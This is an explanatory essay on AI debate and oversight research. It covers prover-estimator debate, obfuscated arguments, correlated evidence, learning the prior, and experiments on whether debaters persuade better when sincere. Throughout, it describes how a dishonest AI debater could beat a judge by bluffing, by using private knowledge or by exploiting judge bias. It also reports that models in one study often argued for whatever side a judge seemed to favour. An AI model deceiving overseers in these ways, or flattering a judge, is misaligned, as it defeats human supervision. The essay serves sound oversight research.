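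When two copies of one model debate, the judge can't use even an accurate track record to tell which one is lying, because both have the same record. If the model's hunches about passports have been right 95% of the time, the judge has good reason to want its honest hunch. But Alice and Bob can both cite the 95%, even though one of them is not reporting what the model actually thinks.

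## The view that intuitive estimates are safe when both debaters share the same knowledge

Two copies of the same model share heuristics and a track record. If Alice lies about what the model knows, Bob can consult the same knowledge and notice. A judge might therefore safely let debaters give estimates without argument, as long as each debater has access to the other's intuitions and one of them earns points for exposing errors.

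In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras built a protocol on this idea, prover-estimator debate. Under this protocol, a dishonest debater can gain almost nothing from an unfounded claim. However, an honest debater needs an argument that still holds despite a few mistakes, and many intuitive claims have no such argument to support them.

### Human judgement and machine heuristics as two oracles

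The model in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* contains two oracles. One, $H$, stands for human judgement, and the other, $D$, for the heuristics that the AI system has learned. Each takes a question and returns "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Two assumptions connect them:

- Whenever $H$ knows an answer, $D$ gives the same one. $D$ may also answer questions that $H$ can't.
- Whenever $D$ answers a question, a program that consults only $H$ could reach the same answer, though it may need many more steps.

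A hunch that no series of human judgements could reproduce therefore falls outside the model.

Because both debaters can consult $D$, "I just know" is a much weaker defence of a claim. Suppose $D$ predicts that the passport will be late, but Alice asserts that it will arrive on time. Bob consults $D$, sees the conflict and challenges her. She then has to write out steps that a human could check, as in doubly-efficient debate.

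The problem starts when $D$ returns "I don't know" and Alice answers anyway. Bob knows she is bluffing but not whether her answer is correct. If she bluffs on a thousand questions and gets exactly one wrong, he can't tell which branch to choose. This is how obfuscated arguments arise in the model. Bob can tell the judge that $D$ has no answer to any of the thousand questions, but the judge can't consult $D$ to check.

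### An opponent who only gives probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true; he no longer has to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. Reviewers often can't find the bug, but they can say where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

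The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, for example by claiming that the new code works. Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw then comes out "yes" with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims, such as what each of several tests demonstrates.
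3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, allowing for the ways they depend on each other. He doesn't argue for his numbers.
4. A second draw uses Bob's numbers to mark each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule combines the marks into a result for the whole claim. Alice gains points if the result lies on the side of Bob's earlier probability that she named, and loses points if it lies on the other side.
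5. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's probability for it becomes the new number in dispute, and they go back to step 2.
6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judges the statement, and this judgement takes the place of the draw.

Number the rounds downwards from $d$ to 0. Let $p_k$ be Bob's number in round $k$, and let $m_k$ be 1 if the result is yes and 0 if it is no. Let $a_k$ be $+1$ if Alice calls Bob's number too low, $-1$ if she calls it too high and 0 if she accepts it. Alice then receives

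$$r^k\,a_k\,(m_k-p_k),$$

and Bob loses the same amount. The reward ratio $r$ is less than 1, so the stakes grow from round to round and are highest when the human judges. Alice's reward for her opening answer is at most $r^{d+1}$, the smallest stake of all.

Alice can't profit on average from challenging an accurate number. Suppose Bob says 20% and the result is yes 20% of the time. If she calls this too low, she gains 0.8 of the stake one time in five and loses 0.2 of it the other four times, which averages zero. Calling it too high also averages zero.

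### Why the estimator can't bluff either

Bob's numbers are intuitive claims too, and a dishonest Bob could give a true claim a low probability. The growing stakes are meant to prevent this.

In a debate with one layer of subclaims and a reward ratio of 1/4, the stakes are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Alice correctly answers yes and Bob is honest, he agrees with certainty and she earns 1/16.

Suppose Bob says 20% instead. Alice calls this too low and offers subclaims that are all true. If Bob now estimates them accurately, the result is yes, and she earns $\frac{1}{4}\times 0.8 = 0.2$. To stay consistent with his 20%, he has to give false probabilities to some subclaims so that the result is wrong 80% of the time. If that takes an error of at least 20 percentage points on one of them, Alice picks it, the human confirms that it is true, and she earns $1\times 0.2 = 0.2$. With her opening reward, Bob's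 lie gives her at least 0.2125 on average, more than three times what she would have earned if he had been honest.

This calculation assumes that Bob can't spread a big lie over many tiny ones, which is what the stability condition guarantees. Let $M$ be the rule that combines the subclaims, $z_i^*$ the right answer to subclaim $i$, and $z_i$ the answer drawn from Bob's probabilities. In the corrected version of the paper, from July 2026, an argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every set of probabilities Bob could give,

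$$\Pr[M(z)\neq M(z^*)]\;\le\;\rho\cdot\max_i \Pr[z_i\neq z_i^*].$$

So if no subclaim is off by more than 1%, the main claim is off by at most $\rho$%. The example used $\rho = 4$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set the reward ratio to $1/\rho$, so that the stakes grow exactly as fast as Bob can shrink his errors.

The 2025 version was stricter. It required that if Bob's probabilities shift by less than $\epsilon$, the probability of the result shifts by less than $\rho\epsilon$, with $\rho$ below 1, so errors had to shrink on the way up the tree. This excluded even a simple argument with two steps that must both hold, because two independent errors of 1% produce an error of almost 2% in the conclusion. The corrected version allows such arguments by letting $\rho$ exceed 1, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward is now only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which shrinks quickly as the tree gets deeper.

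### The factoring question again

Bare estimates are enough to defeat the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She splits the range up to its square root into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob can run the standard test, so he puts her main claim at 0%. He knows that exactly one half contains a factor, but not which:

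| Lower half has no factor | Upper half has no factor | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0% |
| True | False | 50% |
| False | True | 50% |
| False | False | 0% |

Bob therefore gives the lower half 50%, and the upper half 0% if the lower half has no factor. The draw never marks both claims true, which is consistent with his 0% for the main claim. If he had treated the halves as independent, the draw would have marked both true 25% of the time. Alice could then have called his 0% too low and gained a quarter of the stake on average.

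Next, Alice has to pick a half and say whether Bob's 50% is too high or too low. She can't factor the number, so she is wrong as often as she is right and gains nothing on average. Further splitting doesn't help her. After twenty splits there are about a million intervals, and Bob gives each a one-in-a-million chance of containing the factor. If Alice picks one at random and calls his confidence in it too low, she gains almost the full stake once in a million debates and loses a millionth of it in the others. Bob no longer needs to find the false step, which he still can't do.

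Under the 2025 rules, Bob estimates the subclaims in sequence, each in light of the draws so far, and the debate continues from that conditional estimate. Suppose the draw marks the lower half as free of factors. Bob must then give 0% to the claim that the upper half is free of factors, even though the random draw has taught him nothing about where the factor is. Alice can pick that claim and call 0% too low. In the next round an honest Bob puts it at 50%, so she gains half the stake on average without knowing where the factor is. If the draw had gone the other way, Bob's estimate would have been 100%, and she could have gained just as much by calling it too high.

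The corrected version fixes this problem by having Bob give a joint distribution, like the table above. The debate then continues from the overall probability of the chosen subclaim, which is 50% for either half. The conditional 0% is used only to check that Bob's numbers are consistent.

### Numbers that the prover can't tell from the truth

Bob's numbers don't have to be accurate. He needs only numbers that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this precise by considering every test $f$ that someone could carry out with Alice's help. Write $h(x)$ for Bob's probabilities on question $x$. Averaged over the questions used in training, the test should give nearly the same result on the true answers as on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities:

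$$\left|\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{truth}}\,[f(x,z,h(x))]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim h(x)}\,[f(x,z,h(x))]\;\right|<\delta.$$

A winning bet against Bob would be a test of this kind. If Alice could regularly spot subclaims that he had rated too high, his average probability for those subclaims would differ from the fraction that are true. So she can gain only a small amount in each round, proportional to $\delta$.

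The proof constructs Bob by correcting him repeatedly. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. As long as some test can distinguish his numbers from the truth, he adjusts them in the direction the test indicates. Each correction uses something Alice can compute, and the number of corrections is limited, so the finished Bob isn't enormously bigger than Alice.

With this Bob as her opponent, Alice's average reward is at most

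$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can reduce by doing more computation. An honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. If $\eta$ is small enough, it pays her to answer correctly. Supervisors could also compare her average reward with this threshold to see whether training has worked.

Nobody can carry out the proof's construction in practice, though, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that ordinary training would find him. This Bob is also designed to counter one particular Alice, so he may do badly once she changes her strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

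Bob may also need considerable extra computation. The bound on his size grows as $1/\eta^2$, so halving the margin $\eta$ quadruples it. With $\rho = 4$ and five layers of subclaims, an honest answer is worth only 1/4,096 of the final stake, and $\eta$ has to be well below that. The bound also contains a factor of at least $2^{2q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each split, because Bob has to represent the probability of every combination of answers. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims, and would be about $4\times10^{59}$ for the 99 published papers in Li and colleagues' example. A cleverer Bob might need much less computation, but the theorem covers only arguments that split into a few pieces at a time.

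The guarantee also holds only on average. Alice may win some debates with a false answer, as long as she doesn't come out ahead across all the training questions.

### When the prover knows something the estimator doesn't

The construction works because Bob can compute whatever Alice can. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a reader asked why Alice couldn't hide a flaw from Bob. Irving replied that the functions available to both debaters in the proof stand for a shared set of heuristics. For language models, this means Alice and Bob are the same model or similar ones. If Bob can also see Alice's thoughts or context, Irving thinks she shouldn't be able to hide anything from him. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects arguments "which A can navigate in ways B can't defend against".

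Identical weights don't make intuitive estimates safe if the two copies have different information. Suppose Alice made the large number by multiplying two primes that Bob has never seen. She knows which half contains the factor, so she can pick that half, call Bob's 50% too high, and win half the stake on average. This refutes her own claim that the number is prime, but she loses little because the opening answer carries the smallest stake. Her winnings from private knowledge can easily exceed the reward for answering correctly.

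The condition also limits which model a laboratory can use as its estimator. An older model, even if people trust it more, would lack some of the newer model's heuristics, and the prover could learn to steer debates towards those heuristics.

Shared heuristics also can't correct the errors of the human who judges the bottom of the argument tree. Another reader imagined judges who find any claim with negative wording improbable. Alice chooses the wording and the branch, so she could make the judge's verdicts contradict each other and then gain whether Bob followed the judge or the facts. Irving's answer separates whether people, with their usual errors, would reach a safe result if they could examine the entire tree from whether debate training reproduces that result. Systematic bias can make the result unsafe even when people examine the entire tree, and a good debate protocol may then only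 reproduce the mistake with less human effort.

### A sound argument that looks obfuscated

Suppose Alice has a sound argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold. A dishonest Bob can assign her conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 99%, claiming that exactly one step is false and he doesn't know which. An honest Bob facing an obfuscated 100-step argument would give the same numbers.

The honest Alice can show that any step she picks is true, but this exposes an error of only one percentage point. For this argument $\rho$ is 100, so the stakes must grow a hundredfold with each layer. After three layers, her guaranteed reward is one hundred-millionth of the final stake. An incentive that small would be very hard to detect in training.

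This was central to Barnes's response to Brown-Cohen and Irving. She praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. In a later reply, she said she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

Jacob Pfau asked whether it wasn't real progress that obfuscation now threatened only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, because a judge could already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She had wanted a way to tell some honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same.

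Barnes thinks debate might still work if obfuscated arguments turn out to be rare in practice, or if a protocol can recognise when debaters have a quick way to find the faulty branch. Mathematicians have such a method for the honest proof about RSA-2048 but not for the list of possible factors. A protocol that could detect this difference would let a judge trust honest arguments that are long and fragile. Barnes adds that it still wouldn't cover things a model knows but can't support with an argument humans could understand.

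Brown-Cohen and Irving concede much of this. They describe their result as one route to stability and say it doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Irving agreed with Barnes's opening comment. He hoped to see more debates with human participants and more datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because he thought most experiments after the original ones had been too weak to detect the problem.

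The correction of July 2026 came after this exchange and helps Barnes's case a little. In her physics arguments, each point splits into a few smaller ones that must all hold. If each point splits into three, an argument with four layers has 81 leaves, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/243 of the final stake. That is small but perhaps usable, but at ten layers it falls to 1/177,147. So the protocol may work for honest arguments of this kind when they are short, though a judge could also check arguments that short in full.

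### Evidence that fails together

An honest prover can make a fragile argument stable by supporting each step several times. The 2025 version of the paper uses a technique that John von Neumann used in 1956 to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Instead of each original question, the human judge answers several others that bear on it independently, and the majority answer counts. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9% of the time. In the theorem, the number of independent pieces of evidence for each question grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

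Asking the judge more questions can't verify that the evidence is independent. This also qualifies the claim that prover-estimator debate is safe even for unstable arguments. The original argument may be safe, but once voting replaces its questions, the debate is about the outcome of the votes, which can be wrong if the evidence isn't independent.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post from August 2026, works out how much harm correlated errors can do. Its author doesn't work on debate and says that no specialist has checked it. Suppose that all the pieces of evidence share a flaw, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty source, that makes them all wrong together 10% of the time. Each piece still has a 10% error rate, so checking them one at a time reveals nothing unusual. But the majority is now wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces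 Alice adds.

Weak correlation matters too. If the errors of any two pieces have a correlation of $c$, then $s$ pieces are worth about

$$\frac{s}{1+(s-1)c}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, a thousand pieces are worth 91 independent ones, and no number of pieces is worth more than 100.

A partial shared blind spot can be worse than a full one, which the post presents as the worst case. If a blind spot makes each piece wrong 51% of the time, it can occur in 19.6% of debates without raising any piece's error rate above 10%. With enough pieces, the majority will nearly always be wrong when the blind spot occurs, so the vote fails almost twice as often as it would with a full blind spot. The post's main point still holds after this correction.

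As a partial defence, the post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and not relying on votes when it is too high. This requires a history of questions with known answers, and a prover could behave well until it had built up a good record.

Bob may not notice a shared blind spot either. The protocol requires him to have the same heuristics as Alice, so if the fault is in those heuristics, he probably has it too.

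### A single hunch

An honest intuitive claim often has only one source, such as a pathologist who recognises a rare tumour at a glance. An honest estimator with the same training would look at the slide and give her diagnosis the same high probability. But the scoring has to make the estimator honest, and it can do that only if the debate eventually reaches something a human can judge.

If a later biopsy will settle the diagnosis, the judge can score Bob's estimate against the result. If nothing will settle it and the pathologist has no subclaims to offer, Bob can say 5% without risking a penalty. The pathologist might try to create subclaims by asking twenty fresh copies of herself to look at the slide. But copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their agreement adds little evidence to her first opinion.

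Pfau suggested studying cases like this with a textbook proof that the debaters see and the judge doesn't. The question is whether the proof uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue that the usual proof would be more natural. Mathematicians make such judgements by taste, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for them would look like.

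Prover-estimator debate therefore distinguishes true hunches from false ones better than a judge who accepts them all or rejects them all. Alice cannot profit from a false hunch if Bob can estimate it as well as she can. A true hunch helps her only if she can connect it to several separate things a human can check, and by then it is no longer purely intuitive.

### Sensitive debate

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues, which bans fragile arguments, handles the same class of problems without asking Bob for probabilities. Alice answers every subclaim. Bob works out which combinations of errors would overturn her conclusion, then picks a subclaim at random in a way that gives him a fair chance of picking a subclaim from any such combination.

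He does this by giving each subclaim a weight $t_i$. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is the argument's sensitivity, which equals $\rho$ in the corrected stability condition. If it exceeds the agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

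Suppose Alice's conclusion needs $A$ to be true along with at least two of $B$, $C$ and $D$, and she says that all four are true. An error in $A$ alone would overturn the conclusion, so $A$ gets a weight of 1. If $A$ is true, overturning it takes two errors among the others, so they get a weight of 1/2 each. The weights total 2.5, so Bob picks $A$ 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. He therefore has a 40% chance of picking a false claim if only $A$ is false, and the same chance if only $B$ and $C$ are false.

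Bob can follow how the argument is structured without knowing which subclaims are true, and that is all he needs to understand. Alice therefore gains nothing from heuristics that he lacks, and he doesn't need a different strategy for each prover. Honest play is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. This should also make training easier, since neither debater has to keep adapting to the other.

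The new protocol helps less with intuitive claims. Alice may state her answers without arguing for them, but any she leaves undefended must hold up if Bob picks it, and the last one must match human judgement. The pathologist with a single unexplained diagnosis would still have nothing to support it at the bottom of the tree. Since Bob no longer estimates anything, his intuitions don't affect the verdict.

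Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might overcome their limit of $\rho^d$ queries by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but they don't have such a protocol yet.

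## The view that the source of an intuition should be checked outside the debate

A pathologist who can recognise a rare tumour at a glance learned to do so from thousands of slides. A debate about one patient is too short to go through them all. But before any debate begins, people could examine what she learned from them, and debaters could then cite the result.

Barnes and Christiano came to favour an approach like this after their physics debates. They think many important decisions depend on arguments too large or too fragile for debate to verify. To supervise a model that makes such decisions, people would have to either find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or have good reason to trust the heuristics the model has learned. For the second option, they point to a method that Christiano proposed in *Learning the prior* (2020). Barnes explains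 a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

The method searches for a written body of knowledge, called $z$, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the training data. People then use $z$ to answer new questions.

### Why fitting the data isn't enough

Many rules can fit the same data, and the one a neural network learns depends on its prior, meaning its tendency, before any training, to learn some rules rather than others. Nobody chooses this prior directly. Christiano points out that training may produce whichever model is easiest for the training algorithm to find, or whichever has the smallest weights, and neither criterion has much to do with what a sensible person would believe.

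Barnes gives the example of a network that learns to name dog breeds from photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. These photographs fit both the rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and the rule "a picture with a lot of white in the bottom half shows a husky". A network that has learned the second rule will do very well on similar photographs but fail to recognize a husky on grass.

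The same thing could happen with questions that people can't check. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later critical account, explains Christiano's worry that a model might learn to give whatever answer its supervisors would find most convincing. On questions the supervisors can check, giving the most convincing answer does as well as telling the truth, and it may be simpler to learn. Barnes told Filan that it could even do better, because training data contains human mistakes, which a model can predict by predicting what people believe.

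### How the search works

Christiano starts with an easy case, where the data is small enough that someone can read all of it and answer the new questions. If there are too many new questions, people can answer a random sample and a model can learn to imitate them. The purpose of $z$ is to handle the hard case, where nobody could read all the data.

Let $D$ be the training data, which consists of questions $x$ with known answers $y$. The procedure is roughly this:

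1. People judge how plausible various candidates for $z$ are in themselves. A model learns to predict these judgements.
2. People receive a candidate $z$ and a single question $x$. Taking $z$ as true, they say how probable each answer is. A model $f$ learns to predict what they say.
3. A computer searches for the $z$ with the highest score.
4. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge samples of it and both models train on those judgements.
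5. People use the winning text, $z^*$, to answer a random sample of the new questions. Another model learns to imitate their answers and deals with the rest.

The score in step 3 is

$$\log \text{Prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log f(y \mid x, z).$$

The first term measures how plausible people find $z$, and the sum measures how well they would predict the data if they relied on it. If the examples are independent given $z$, the total is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, apart from a constant. The winning $z$ is therefore the one a person would consider most probable after reading all the data, although nobody has to consider more than one example at a time. $z$ can also express uncertainty; in Christiano's example, it might be the claim that each infected person infects between 2 and 3 others.

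The model $f$ learns only what people would say, and never trains on the right answers. A commenter worried that $f$ itself would store the knowledge, where nobody could read it. Christiano replied that this would not improve the score, because a fact helps only if it changes what a person who has read $z$ would predict. Because $z$ has to work when someone else uses it, it also differs from an explanation that a model writes for its own answer, which may have nothing to do with how the model reached that answer.

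In step 5, the final model answers questions drawn from the same pool as its training sample, which neural networks are usually good at. But a random sample guarantees only good average behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo described a model that learns from $N$ human answers, then answers $10N$ questions, and gives a catastrophic answer once in every $10N$ on average. Such a model would get through training without a catastrophic answer about 90% of the time, and would then give at least one in use about 63% of the time. Christiano agreed that rare failures need a separate remedy. He claims that without $z$, supervisors wouldn't know enough to tell good answers from bad ones even on average.

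### Huskies on snow

Some invented numbers show how the score deals with the huskies. Suppose people have to say whether each of 100 training pictures shows a husky. Snow is easy to see, so people who follow the snow rule give the right answer a probability of 99% each time. People who follow the wolf rule hesitate over some of the dogs and give it 95%. Before seeing any data, people consider the wolf rule 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. The third row of the table is the wolf rule with an added note that the huskies in this collection all stand on snow.

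| Text of $z$ | Plausibility | Log plausibility | Log fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow means husky | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | −1.0 | −12.5 |
| Huskies are fluffy and wolf-like | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| Wolf rule, with a note about snow in this collection | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | −1.0 | −7.9 |

The snow rule fits the data better than the plain wolf rule, but people reject it because they find it absurd once they see it written down. When they later look at a husky on grass, the wolf rule gives them the right answer.

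But the plain wolf rule wins only because there is so little data. Its advantage in plausibility is fixed, while the snow rule gains a little on it with every picture and overtakes it at the 168th. With millions of examples, how plausible people find a text matters only when the texts fit almost equally well. The longer text fits as well as the snow rule and is 100 times as plausible, so it stays ahead however many pictures there are. People also learn from it that the snow is a peculiarity of the first collection, so they will ignore snow in new pictures. The method can therefore avoid being misled by a pattern that fits slightly better, but only if the search finds a text that describes the pattern as a coincidence.

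### What changes in a debate

In Barnes's mechanics example, the two debaters could each cite only their own experience with energy or forces. With $z$, they can look up such problems. The debate then ends either in a reasoning step the judge can check or in something that, as Barnes puts it, "we learned from data".

Suppose that, according to entry 212 of $z$, arguments from energy give the right answer more often than arguments from forces in problems without friction. Alice then cites entry 212 instead of saying "I just know that energy is the better approach here". Bob can reply that she has misstated the entry, that this problem involves friction, or that a later entry makes an exception for problems of this type. The judge can settle any of these objections by reading a few lines.

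Citing an entry is harder for a dishonest debater than making an assertion, because the debaters don't write $z$. The search fixes $z$ before either debater knows which side to defend, and selects it for predicting data rather than winning debates. Suppose $z$ supports 60% of the true intuitive claims that debaters might want to make and 10% of the false ones. If the judge initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, learning that $z$ supports it should raise that to 0.6/0.7, or 86%. Training can't raise the 10% by teaching debaters to sound confident, but it can teach them to look for places where $z$ is wrong and build their cases there, so the figure will probably be higher among the false claims they choose to make.

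Bob may also think that entry 212 is false. He can't refute it from his own experience, since that would be another intuitive claim. But the judge could have a computer delete the entry and recalculate the score. If the score doesn't fall, the data gives no reason to keep the entry, unless another entry has much the same content. This takes a pass through the data, but no further argument between the debaters.

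Barnes prefers $z$ to debate here mainly because it takes less work. Even if debaters could test a heuristic by repeatedly halving the training data, they would have to repeat the test every time one of them relied on it. The search for $z$ happens only once, and every later debate can use the result. Scoring many candidates for $z$ also takes a lot of work, but models that imitate people can do nearly all of it.

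The problem remains for any claim that has no support in $z$. If the judge gives such a claim no weight, the debate loses completeness for anything the search did not record.

### Judging a text that nobody can read

A few pages of background material wouldn't hold what a large model learns from billions of examples. Christiano originally imagined that this material, $z$, might be as long as a library, with another model producing any passage on request. Two AI systems would debate what to predict about $x$, assuming everything in $z$ is true, and would cite the few passages that matter, so the judge would never need to read the rest.

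This may work for using $z$, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that judging $z$ is much harder. Someone who answers a question using Wikipedia needs to find only one or two good articles, but to say how plausible $z$ is, they would in effect have to judge the whole encyclopaedia at once. Even if each of 1,000 independent entries is 99.9% certain, the probability that all are true is only 37%.

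The entries usually won't be independent, and people would have to allow for that. In *learning the smooth prior*, Irving tentatively argues that assigning joint probabilities to similar statements is an obstacle for the method. His example is a model that can turn a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through a long series of tiny changes. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, but the first and last are unrelated, and there is no natural place to divide the series. If $z$ states one fact in 50 slightly different ways and the fact has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all 50 statements are true is also close to 90%. Treating them as independent would give 0.5%.

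It would help if people could judge a few entries at a time and combine the results, but this can fail even in a simple case. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives the example of three statements about the roll of a four-sided die: that it is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4. Any two are both true 25% of the time, and so are all three. If the last statement is instead that the roll is 2 or 3, any two are still both true 25% of the time, but all three can never be true together. A dishonest debater could therefore defend a contradictory $z$ by showing the judge that every pair of entries is compatible. Rohin Shah says that relying on such shortcuts requires some way to stop debaters from using them where they don't apply.

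A partial reply is that nobody needs the absolute probability of $z$. Christiano and Barnes both suggest asking people which of two versions is more plausible. If the versions differ by one entry, people only have to judge how probable that entry is, given the rest of $z$. This avoids the tiny probabilities, but the rest of $z$ may still be as long as a library. A debater would have to point out any passage that conflicts with the new entry, and if such a passage exists but neither debater can find it, the judge faces the problem of obfuscated arguments again. Christiano accepts that this holds debate to a somewhat higher standard, since it must produce sensible judgements of plausibility as well as right answers.

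Irving also considered whether the best version of the method would just be debate with cross-examination, in which case $z$ would add nothing. By the time he finished writing, he no longer quite believed this.

### Text that persuades and is false

The search looks for text that people find plausible, so it might find text that is merely persuasive. The score partly protects against this. An entry that people consider 50% likely lowers the score by about 0.7, so it stays only if it improves their predictions enough to make up the loss. An attractive falsehood that has no bearing on the data will therefore drop out.

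This works only if people judge consistently. Adding a claim to a text can't make the text more probable, but people may feel that it does, especially if the new claim seems to explain the others. The search would then favor satisfying stories over more probable texts. Supervisors could prevent this particular error with a rule that adding a claim never raises a text's plausibility.

Falsehoods that improve predictions, like the snow rule, are more dangerous than those that don't. The training answers may reflect common human errors. A $z$ that repeats those errors would fit the answers well and seem plausible to people who make the same errors, so neither term of the score would count against it.

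Another commenter asked how an untrustworthy learning process could be relied on to produce a trustworthy $z$. If the network that guides the search had aims of its own, it would have a reason to write entries that look harmless but mislead people later. Christiano would have people demonstrate how to propose and revise hypotheses, and train the search to imitate them. That should keep the search closer to texts people would write, but also make it slower to find anything they wouldn't have thought of.

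### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Some heuristics may have no readable form. Barnes notes that describing dog breeds in words is probably much harder than teaching someone with pictures, and people are unusually good at vision. It is far less clear how anyone could write instructions for predicting how a protein folds. She told Filan that writing out everything learned by AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, would be "horribly inefficient", and that people would have no idea what the text meant.

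She suggests that $z$ could instead be a neural network with notes attached. One note might label neuron 327 as responding to dogs' ears, and another might label the final neuron as indicating whether the dog is a husky. The search would adjust the network and the notes together. People could then use the ear detector without knowing how it works, much as a blind person could label pictures with reliable detectors for ears, tails and fur.

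The notes might be false. If every husky in the data stands on snow, a snow detector labelled "husky" gives perfect answers. But people can look at how the parts connect. If the supposed husky detector takes no input from the detectors for ears, tail or fur, they should find the label implausible and lower the score. This is close to microscope AI, a proposal associated with the researcher Chris Olah, in which people study what a trained network has learned and use that knowledge without running the network itself. OpenAI built a collection of such visualisations for image classifiers, and Barnes reports that the team learned a lot about dog breeds from it.

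It is unclear whether people could extract everything a network knows in this way. The hardest case is a $z$ with one entry, "believe whatever this network says", which fits the data as well as the network does. Barnes told Filan that people's plausibility ratings would have to penalize this entry heavily, so that any text that reveals more of the network's structure would score better. But if no such text exists for some piece of knowledge, people must either reject the entry and lose that knowledge, or accept it and let a debater cite it for anything the network outputs, which is hardly better than "I just know". People then have to choose between soundness and completeness when they write $z$, instead of the judge choosing during the debate.

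Christiano became less hopeful about very long texts. He later commented that $z$ only has to match what the network's weights contain, so it should be about as large as the weights, and that it would probably have to look a lot like them. He wanted to solve the problem first for people with plenty of time to study $z$. Irving also thinks the method will probably end with $z$ being some version of the weights.

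Ordinary training is also simpler than this method and may work better. Christiano admits that finding $z$ could be much harder than training a network directly on the data. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, and in her written account she describes the method as more a research proposal than an algorithm. Neither she nor Christiano reports a test of it. The search for $z$ is somewhat similar to prompt optimisation, in which a computer searches for written instructions that improve a language model's performance. In June 2026, a commenter linked to Barnes's account under a post about the paper "Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible". But ordinary prompt optimisation selects instructions only by how well they work, so it has no equivalent of the human judgement that rules out the snow rule.

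*Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether to give up and work on interpreting networks directly, but leaves the question open. Irving replied that interpretation wouldn't avoid the difficulty. If part of what a network has learned is statistical, any tool that reports it to people will have to simplify, for instance by describing only how a few statements at a time depend on each other. He thinks this could still be safe if the simplified account is close enough to what the network has learned that the difference falls within a safety margin, or if researchers have a reliable way to make the network act only on what people can interpret.

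## What experiments show about confident claims without support

Most of the figures so far for how often debaters make false claims, and how often a rule fails to stop them, are invented for illustration. Researchers have measured related quantities in debates between people and between language models. But in nearly all of these debates, the honest side could show the judge support for its claims, such as a passage of text or a line of algebra.

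### Whether sincerity persuades

A judge could give some weight to a bare assertion if debaters were more convincing when they believed what they said. Carro, Mester and colleagues looked for this effect in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, and the rest were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then dropped every question if rewording it changed any model's answer, which left 145.

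The models debated one another on these questions, arguing both sides, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged who won. All four models did better when they argued for what they believed. The same was true when a single model tried to persuade the judge without an opponent.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's opinions might explain it instead. In debates where both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever model argued for it. The four models also agreed about many of the dilemmas, such as consistently putting obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge shared these common views, a model arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's belief too, and would have won more often even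 if it argued no better.

A second comparison makes this explanation more plausible. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It preferred the arguments against the model's belief and rated them clearer and more relevant for all four models. These arguments also tended to contain more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that when people lie, the effort produces longer, more elaborate accounts, which can look like better work. They aren't sure that this carries over to AI systems. If it does, a judge who treats a well-made argument as a sign of sincerity will tend to favour the insincere side.

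In some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of a judge who leaned against the model's own belief. The model often chose the side the judge seemed to prefer, but it rarely argued against its belief without such a description.

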